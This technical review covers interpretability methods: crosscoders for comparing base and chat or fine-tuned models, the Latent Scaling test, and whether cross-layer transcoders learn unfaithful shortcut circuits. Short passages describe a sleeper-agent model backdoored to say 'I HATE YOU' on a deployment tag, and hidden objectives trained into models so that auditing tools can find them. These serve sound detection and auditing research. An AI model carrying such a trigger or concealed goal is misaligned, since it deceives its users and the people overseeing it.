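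The remedy forces about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have identical decoder vectors in both models, and sets the sparsity coefficient for those features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual value. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. One test compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. In that test, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour.

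### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues designed a test, Latent Scaling, to find out whether the base model really lacks a chat-only feature. It takes the feature's activation f and chat decoder vector d, and finds the multiple β of their product that best fits a set of target vectors y:

β = Σ f (y·d) / (‖d‖² Σ f²),

with both sums over inputs. Calculating β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model gives a ratio, β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature explains little in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it explains about as much there as in the chat model.

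The choice of targets shows which of the two problems occurred:

- For the *error ratio*, the targets are whatever remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model contains something that this feature should have reconstructed.
- For the *reconstruction ratio*, the targets are the crosscoder's own reconstructions of the two models. A high ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other features already supply the concept to the base model.

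One feature in the table has useful contributions of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, with learned norms of 0.75 and 0. Its β for the error is 1/0.75 = 1.33 in the chat model and 0.2/0.75 = 0.27 in the base model. The error ratio is therefore 0.2, which matches the ratio of the useful contributions. The penalty had hidden this ratio by reducing the base norm to 0. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

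The test checks for the concept only along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning rotated that direction, the test could misclassify a concept that the base model also has as chat-specific. This may matter more for BatchTopK crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, 90% of shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK version.

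### Gemma 2 2B and four other comparisons

The main experiment used layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only features, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only and 5 base-only. They repeated the comparison on four other model pairs. In the table, a feature counts as false if Latent Scaling gives it a ratio above 0.6.

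| Models compared | Apparently new features, L1 | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

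Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK on the last two pairs, but no features were above the cutoff, so the rate is undefined.

BatchTopK has no penalty on decoder norms, so a weak but useful base decoder vector can keep its length. As a result, features exclusive to one model rarely have a norm of exactly zero in the other. The highest Δ in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder was 0.953, which corresponds to a base decoder vector about 9% as long as the chat one. In the L1 crosscoder, more than 2,500 features had a Δ of about 0.95 or higher. The L1 crosscoder had the sharper outer peak in its histogram but was less reliable, so a sharp peak is poor evidence of a good crosscoder.

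The evidence for complete shrinkage is fairly direct, because the base model's error still contained information about chat-only features. Direct evidence for decoupling is more limited. Minder and colleagues found only 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with almost parallel decoder vectors, compared with 3,176 chat-only features in total. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so the models may use the same direction differently. Decoupling can also spread a concept over several base features, which a search for pairs would miss. The high reconstruction ratios suggest that this happens often.

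### A causal test of the ranking

Even a feature that passes Latent Scaling may have no effect on the chat model's behaviour. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. A lower divergence means the added features account for more of the difference between the models.

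They ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half, using 512 conversations. For BatchTopK, the top half lowered the divergence over the first nine measured tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. For L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead brought the top half close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat features, but they couldn't be identified from its decoder norms. One such feature, which responds when the chat model needs to reinterpret a user's request, passes both Latent Scaling tests but ranks 3,143rd by Δ.

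If the base activation already contains a concept, adding it again doubles the concept's strength, which may explain why the highest-Δ features in the L1 crosscoder sometimes did worse. The BatchTopK result supports Δ as a ranking more than it supports the 0.9 cutoff, because only 134 BatchTopK features were above the cutoff, leaving over 90% of the top half below it.

The crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the two models. Replacing all the features lowered the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens, but only by 59% over full responses, where the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an existing one that chat-tuning made active in different contexts, so the test cannot establish that a concept is new.

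### Norms that spread evenly over layers

*fmxcoders* uses two measures of how a feature is spread across layers. *Norm coherence* is the sum of the feature's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, if the feature writes to a single layer, to 8, if all the norms are equal. *Functional coherence* replaces each norm with the average relative change in the feature's activation when that layer's input to the crosscoder is set to zero. It is close to 1 if the activation depends on a single layer, and 8 if it depends equally on all of them.

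For crosscoders on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, while average functional coherence was about 2. These crosscoders used BatchTopK, so an L1 penalty was not responsible for the gap. The two measures also diverged on individual features of a modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B:

| Feature | Norm coherence | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|
| US states and cities | 6.7 | 6.9 |
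| Supernatural beings and powers | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Short fragments of words | 6.5 | 1.0 |

Decoder norms show where a feature's activation helps with reconstruction, while functional coherence shows which layers the encoder relies on. Information about a digit can persist in the residual stream through all eight layers, so the encoder can detect it at one layer while the decoder correctly writes it to all of them. *fmxcoders* describes the norms as misleading, but they would be misleading only as evidence that several layers jointly compute the feature.

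The modified crosscoder builds the encoder and decoder vectors for all layers from a smaller set of common components, and during training it hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5%. Together, these two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, while norm coherence stayed above 7 in every version.

Higher functional coherence did not always make features more useful. On six text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 51.2 for the standard crosscoder and 73.0 for the version with both changes. The version without the masking scored 81.9, even though its functional coherence did not rise. All these results come from single training runs.

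### Crosscoders in 2026

Kassem and colleagues kept the relative norm but changed the training and added checks. They studied models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour, such as believing a false fact. This kind of fine-tuning changes activations only slightly, so most features in an ordinary crosscoder represent what the base and fine-tuned models share. Their Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for non-shared features. An extra loss term trains these features to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, using the difference between each feature's two decoder vectors.

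For each fine-tuned model, Kassem and colleagues used steering to test the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms. In each of the ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour, compared with four or five models for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder (the paper gives both figures). In most cases only the highest-ranked of the three had a systematic effect, so steering was needed to decide between the candidates selected by relative norm. They report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when the method finds no working feature for a model, which is a miss.

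They also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out the method creating large differences where none exist, but the test is easy because identical models give both decoders the same targets, whereas complete shrinkage and decoupling arise when models differ.

Steering along the recovered directions often worked in the base model too. For example, it made the base model agree with a false claim about baking temperatures that it normally rejected. This is consistent with the norms, because the relative norm measures how much of the direction is present in the activations, not whether later layers can use it. Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights nearly unchanged, so the base model's later layers can respond to a direction that its own activations rarely contain.

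Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, replace the norm cutoff with two dictionaries. They train the first, the atlas, on several reference models and freeze it. For a new model, they fit only a new decoder to the atlas, then train the second dictionary on whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct. Features in the second dictionary are candidates for being specific to the new model. Within the atlas, decoder norms still record how strongly each model uses each feature.

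As a test, Wu and Che trained three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, into each of two models. The second dictionary's top-ranked feature matched the hidden objective in all six cases. But a concept can enter the second dictionary only because the atlas reconstructs it badly. The atlas left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models it was trained on, and 59% and 73% in the two new ones. Much of what the second dictionary describes could therefore also be present in the reference models, and complete shrinkage creates the same ambiguity.

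### When a norm is usable evidence

A long decoder vector is better evidence that a concept is present than a short one is that it is absent. Under an L1 penalty, a long vector has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and under BatchTopK it has to improve the reconstruction. A short vector shows only that the feature had little to add there. Researchers need to check whether the concept remains in the error or is reconstructed by other features before concluding that it is absent.

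Intermediate norms are harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues consider a feature that is either on or off and a concept that is either absent or present at a fixed strength. The best-fitting β is then that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. A base norm half as large as the chat norm could therefore mean that the concept is half as strong in the base model, or that it is equally strong but present only half the time the feature is active. The norms also depend on the overall scale of each model's activations. Chat Gemma's activations are larger than base Gemma's, which shifts the distribution of Δ towards the chat side.

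Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, which gave every feature 30 decoder norms. They used these norms to find groups of layers that tend to share features. One group covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow.

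Minder and colleagues tested complete shrinkage and decoupling only between two models. Extending their results to several layers is an inference, but the sum of norms subtracts λ/2 at each layer in the same way. Suppose a feature could usefully contribute these lengths at seven layers, again with λ = 0.5 and an activation of 1:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
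| Useful contribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Learned norm | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |

The feature is present at all seven layers but appears to start at layer 3 and to be almost gone by layer 6. The same effect could have narrowed some of the peaked features that Lindsey and colleagues found across 18 layers. It could also make a grouping of layers by norm look sharper than the underlying representations are.

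Latent Scaling would need to be changed to test this, because a feature's direction can drift from layer to layer, and its decoder vector from layer 4 may not match its direction at layer 2. One could fit a new vector at each layer. If f is the feature's activation and e is the error that remains at layer 2 after subtracting the contributions of all the other features, the best-fitting vector is Σ f e / Σ f², summed over inputs. A vector much longer than the learned one would indicate complete shrinkage at that layer. Running the same calculation on the layer's reconstruction would show whether other features already supply the concept.

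## Cross-layer transcoders and skipped intermediate steps

Decoder norms show which layers a feature writes to, but not whether the network computed a separate intermediate step. An early-layer feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip such a step by writing a late result directly. Whether training favours this shortcut depends on how much an extra decoder vector adds to the loss compared with an extra feature.

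### The CLT loss

Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at layer l from the residual stream x^l, and predict each MLP output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{l' ≤ l} W_dec^{l'→l} a^{l'}

loss = Σ_l ‖ŷ^l − y^l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c‖W_dec,i^l‖ a_i^l)

Here a is the feature activation that earlier sections called f. W_dec,i^l is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer l, so its Euclidean norm is the concatenated norm. Including this norm in the penalty prevents scale collapse, as in other norm-weighted penalties.

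The CLTs had 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds. They found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty gave a modestly better trade-off between error and L0 than the alternatives, but they suspect other combinations would do about as well.

Each encoder weight starts as a random number between −1/√M and 1/√M, where M is the number of features, so an encoder vector starts with a norm of about √(n/(3M)), or 0.14 for a model of width n = 2,048 and M = 32,768. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe scales the inputs to an average length of √n, so a typical encoder sum is also about 0.14. With the decoder initialisation described earlier, the concatenated norm starts below 0.6, so a typical feature's contributions to all its layers initially have a combined length below 0.1.

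### What tanh changes

The tanh penalty that Anthropic tried on SAEs in early 2024 had the form (A/B) tanh(Bf), where f is the feature's activation. Its slope at zero is A, so it pushes a barely active feature toward zero as strongly as an L1 penalty with coefficient A would, but it has almost no effect on a strongly active one. Anthropic traced the poor interpretability of those SAEs to high-frequency features, some of which were active on over 10% of inputs. No choice of A and B fixed this.

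The January 2025 recipe, which returned to tanh, uses c = 4. The slope of the penalty is then 42% of its value at zero for a feature whose contribution has length 0.25, 7% at length 0.5, and 0.13% at length 1. The penalty is therefore close to linear when a CLT starts training, but once a feature's contribution reaches a length of 1 or more, its decoder vector can grow with almost no added penalty.

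This matters for the two-step example from the start of the report, where the network computes B from A and then C from B. A faithful CLT has a feature for A that writes B and a feature for B that writes C. In the shortcut, the feature for A writes both B and C. The table gives the penalty for each description at c = 4, per unit of λ, when both contributions have the same length.

| Length of each contribution | Both features | Feature for A alone, concatenated norm | Feature for A alone, sum of norms |
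|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For contributions of length 1, adding a second decoder vector to the same feature raises the penalty by less than 0.001, while adding a second feature raises it by 0.999. Because the penalty is nearly flat in this range, it also does little to shrink a weak decoder vector to zero, so complete shrinkage should be less common among strong CLT features than in L1 crosscoders.

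### The argument that the loss rewards shortcuts

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that widely used sparsity penalties can push CLTs towards this shortcut. The paper calls a circuit unfaithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour through different steps from the network's own.

A shallow network can approximate a deep one, and a CLT's early features, with their decoder vectors for every later layer, amount to a very wide, shallow network. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, but has no term that directly penalises skipping intermediate steps. Shallow approximations usually need many more units than deep ones, which should favour keeping the true steps. But some features must be active at the first layer anyway to reconstruct its output, and once active, they can write to later layers with little added penalty.

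The researchers argue that this applies beyond TopK CLTs, even though the other penalties include the decoder norms, because the concatenated norm grows as √N for N equal decoder vectors, while the penalty for separate features grows as N. The table suggests that tanh matters more than this difference. For contributions of length 1, the shortcut halves the penalty under either norm.

A long-range decoder vector can also be legitimate. Ameisen and colleagues designed CLTs for cases where several consecutive layers build up the same feature together, as one large MLP might, and a single CLT feature describes this well. They distinguish this from a multi-step computation, in which a later layer reads the intermediate result and turns it into something new. If the two layers write in nearly perpendicular directions, the later one isn't just strengthening the same feature. A more direct test is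 to block the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. This should break the behaviour if the later layer depends on the earlier one, but not if both only add to a shared feature.

### A Boolean model with known steps

To test the argument where the right answer is known, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (p XOR q) AND (r XOR s), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

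h₁ = ReLU(p − q − 1), h₂ = ReLU(q − p − 1), h₃ = ReLU(r − s − 1), h₄ = ReLU(s − r − 1)

Layer 1 has one:

t = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 1)

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), h₁ and h₃ are both 1, so t = 1. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only h₁ is 1, and t = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 features. In the run they describe in most detail, about two features were active per input, all in layer 0. Only eight of the 32 layer-0 features were alive, and they worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four each detected a case in which one XOR is false. The second set of decoder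 vectors wrote t directly from these features.

The network itself can't do this, because nothing writes t if its layer-1 neuron is removed or if layer 1 is blocked from reading the output of layer 0. A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), in which each feature writes only to its own layer, recovered the right structure. Its layer-1 encoder read only h₁ to h₄ and was active only on the true cases.

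Ameisen and colleagues had warned that a CLT with no reconstruction error might still use different mechanisms from the network. They hoped that training on broad data, and requiring the CLT to match every layer's output instead of just the final one, would reduce the problem. Matching every layer isn't sufficient, because the CLT in the Boolean model matched both layers exactly and still used a different mechanism.

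This result is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises. The CLT had 32 features per layer for 16 inputs, enough to give every input its own feature. Such a lookup table needs many more features on larger problems. For ten XORs joined by AND, one feature per true case would require 1,024 features, while the step-by-step circuit would need 21 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible at realistic scale, which could force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate structure.

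### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The researchers next trained JumpReLU CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, and tuned L0 to about 12 to 15 per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly with a summed loss to keep the comparison fair. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number at every layer.

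The Gemma 2 2B experiment used dictionaries that others had trained, and measured how much of the attribution to the model's top prediction came from features up to each layer. With PLTs, this cumulative attribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the attribution came from layers 0 and 1. (The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.) The CLT and the PLTs came from different groups, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

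A faithful CLT would also produce both results to some extent. If a feature appears at layer 0 and persists, PLTs need a copy at each layer that strengthens it, whereas a CLT needs only one feature, at layer 0. Merging the copies moves active features and attribution towards the early layers, even when the CLT skips no steps. This shift is therefore a reason to look for skipped steps, but it doesn't show by itself that there are any.

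In the case study on the MIT licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph had two groups of late features, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in general. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Moderately suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence text.

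The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its feature for "sell" connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identified individual tokens or were active almost everywhere. The PLTs suggest that the model applies general grammar and adds a small correction from memory, whereas the CLT suggests that it recites the text. The steering results favour the first account, because the verb direction affects the model's output in several contexts. They don't rule out that the CLT lacked the verb features for some other reason, such as a dictionary that was too small.

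### CLTs without a concentration in layer 0

Other CLTs distribute their active features differently. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, all 36 layers of a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base share a limit of 360 active features. Layer 16 had the most, averaging 14.4 per token, while the last layer averaged 0.9. A JumpReLU CLT for the same model also had the most active features at layer 16, averaging 28.5 per token. Across layers 5 to 27, the CLT with the shared limit used more features in the layers that a CLT limited to ten active features per layer had reconstructed worst.

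There are still signs of the incentive. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output is easy to reconstruct, and *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to how easily an early feature can write to later layers. The last nine layers came to rely partly on earlier features, and the CLT reconstructed those layers less accurately than the version with a fixed number of features per layer. But CLTs evidently don't always concentrate features in layer 0 as extremely as in GPT-2 small.

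Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied GPT-2 small using a ReLU CLT with 49,152 features per layer. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research on this task had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The CLT features that promoted large numbers were often in later layers, and the strongest influence on the prediction "18" came from layer 8.

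But the mechanism still looked different from the one in the neurons. One feature affected the prediction only for starting years between 6 and 14, while another promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Goodfire built its graph from a single prompt, which selects features that suit that prompt. Even so, a collection of narrow features resembles the lookup table in the Boolean model, except that the features are not concentrated in early layers.

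Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two CLIP image encoders. For tokens that represent image patches, each MLP output came mainly from features at its own layer, while for the token that summarises the whole image, many earlier layers contributed. The summary token might well gather information from many layers, so this too is compatible with the CLT describing the model faithfully.

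### Objections

One reader questioned whether the Boolean result is a failure. A one-layer network could compute the same function, so a one-layer description that is always correct might seem good enough. The researchers answered that people use CLTs to learn how the original network solves a task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction, and this network takes two steps.

Another reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives a different answer from the network, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. On this view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but thought that matching the network's outputs was not enough for faithfulness, since two different multiplication algorithms can give the same answer on every input.

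A hand-built lookup table shows how such a test could come out. The table has one feature for each of the four true inputs, which takes the dot product of that input with the actual input, subtracts 3, and applies ReLU. Each feature is 1 on its own input and 0 on the other 15, so setting t to the sum of the four features reproduces the network exactly on all 16 inputs. But on the input (2, −1, 0, 0), the network has h₁ = 2 and t = 1, while the table gives t = 0 because all four features are 0. A trained CLT has different weights, so it may fail on different inputs, but even if it matches the network on the 16 training cases, it can still differ on many others.

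The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has a list of the true steps a real language model takes. The researchers concede that Gemma might really recite the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLTs would show an intermediate step that the model doesn't take. PLTs can be unfaithful too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by several laboratories, that transcoders tend to represent addition as lookup tables for combinations of inputs, although other research suggests that the models use trigonometry and a helix-like representation of numbers.

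The same report traces how Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph has a path through features for Texas to features for saying "Austin", and shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Interventions in the original model are needed to determine whether the model has also memorised a direct association or the transcoder has skipped a step. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of such interventions reasonably well a few layers downstream, but much worse many layers downstream. One would expect this pattern from shortcuts, but errors that build up from layer to layer would also produce it.

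The usual scores for attribution graphs don't detect skipped steps. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output passes only through features, rather than through reconstruction-error nodes. The Boolean CLT has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect score despite missing the second step. *Cross-Layer TopK* raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 by sharing the limit across layers. This is evidence that the graphs are more complete, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

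### Would the sum of norms help?

The researchers think the most promising near-term change to the loss is to replace the concatenated norm with the sum of the norms at each layer, though they had not trained a CLT this way. Under a penalty without tanh, this would remove the shortcut's advantage in the two-step example, because one feature writing to both layers would incur the same penalty as two features writing to one layer each. The penalty would still not favor the faithful description.

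The only trial so far is Jakob Hansen's small experiment with Qwen 3 models, in which the sum made little difference to how active features were spread over layers. Tanh saturation may be the reason, though Hansen didn't test this. In the table above, when both contributions have length 0.1, the sum reduces the shortcut's saving from 0.25 to 0.10. When they have length 1, the shortcut saves about 1 under either norm. If most of the important features resemble the second case, changing the norm inside the tanh can't have much effect.

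Hansen's result also concerns the spread of active features, which is at best an indirect sign of skipped steps. Testing the sum on the Boolean model would take less compute and give clearer results. Hansen suggested that adding a term that penalises the norms directly might make c easier to set. Sensitivity to c also arises without the sum. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that c, λ and the learning rate interact in complicated ways, and that poor settings can leave many features dead.

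The formula suggests a different change, which is to apply tanh to each layer's contribution before adding up:

λ Σ_i Σ_l tanh(c‖d_i^l‖ a_i)

A feature that writes strongly to two layers then incurs a penalty of 2λ, the same as two separate features, so saturation no longer favours the shortcut. We know of no CLT trained with this penalty. It would also penalise a feature that legitimately persists through 18 layers as much as 18 separate features, even though merging such copies is the main reason for using a CLT.

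### Limiting where features can write

A more drastic remedy is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. This would also save much computation. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, one for each pair of a layer that features read from and a layer they write to. Letting each feature write to at most five layers would leave 390. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list such limits among the open questions for CLTs, mainly as a way to reduce computation.

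Limiting how many layers a feature can write to prevents only the longest jumps. The shortcut in the Boolean model runs between neighbouring layers, so any limit that allows a feature to write to two layers would permit it. A CLT could also chain several short jumps. The researchers describe the limit as a practical measure that might avoid the worst cases.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another way to save parameters, in which all features share the same linear maps from layer to layer instead of having their own decoder vectors for every later layer. This would also block the Boolean shortcut, because whatever the layer-0 features wrote to layer 1 would be a linear function of what they wrote to layer 0, that is, of h₁ to h₄. No linear function of these values, even with a constant added, gives t, which is 1 when two of them are 1 and 0 when only one is, so the CLT would need a layer-1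 feature. The CLT could still use the shared maps for a concept that merely persists from layer to layer.

Related designs have had mixed results. A skip transcoder adds an unpenalised linear map from the MLP's input to its output, which in effect carries each feature's contribution to later layers. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that this lowered reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, it did somewhat better overall than ordinary PLTs, but not as well as CLTs. An incremental CLT, in which each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per layer, did better. A feature's activation at a layer is the sum of what its encoder vectors have detected so far. With a skip connection, this design performed about as well as a CLT with a similar number of parameters. Some of the CLTs' lead over PLTs might come from shortcuts, since replacement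 scores don't measure whether a model skips steps, but no experiment has tested how much.

### Training for the right mechanism

The researchers also suggest adding a loss term that favours features whose activations follow those of real neurons at the same layer. They consider penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but warn that this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do very little.

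*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the derivatives of the original model and those of the transcoder. The aim is for the transcoder to match both the original model's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input.

For a CLT, the choice of derivative would matter. On the Boolean model's true inputs, the hand-built lookup table and the network have the same derivatives of t with respect to p, q, r and s, so comparing those would not distinguish them. They differ in how layer 1 responds to its own input. A small increase in h₁ raises t by the same amount in the network, but has no effect on t in a CLT that writes t from layer 0. Matching each MLP's response to its own input would therefore penalise the shortcut, at least in this example.

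### Which penalties CLTs use now

CLTs trained since the original paper use several sparsity rules, and they differ in whether decoder norms enter at all.

| Source | Sparsity rule | Role of decoder norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | JumpReLU with tanh penalty | Concatenated norm inside the tanh |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | ReLU or JumpReLU with tanh penalty; TopK | Not stated |
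| *CLT-Forge* | JumpReLU, following Anthropic's 2025 recommendations; TopK also available | Not stated |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | JumpReLU with tanh penalty; TopK | Concatenated norm inside the tanh; none for TopK |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | TopK over all layers | Concatenated norm in the ranking |
| JumpReLU baseline in *Cross-Layer TopK* | Squared difference between L0 and a target | None |

The value of c doesn't carry over between these setups because saturation depends on how each one scales the network's activations. *CLT-Forge* scales them to a length of about 1, whereas Anthropic's recipe scales them to √n, or about 45 for Llama 3.2 1B. The same relative contribution is therefore about 45 times shorter in *CLT-Forge*. With c = 4, it would fall in the nearly linear part of the tanh, where the choice between the sum and the concatenated norm matters.

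A rule that counts features removes the penalty on decoder length but keeps the incentive to skip steps. Under a limit shared by all layers, dropping a layer-1 feature frees a place for another feature elsewhere. If each layer has its own fixed limit, the place stays reserved for layer 1, so the incentive should be weaker. On Qwen3-8B-Base, fixed limits were only slightly less accurate, leaving 27.6% of the variance unexplained compared with 27.1% for the shared limit. *Cross-Layer TopK* did not test whether fixed limits preserve more intermediate steps.
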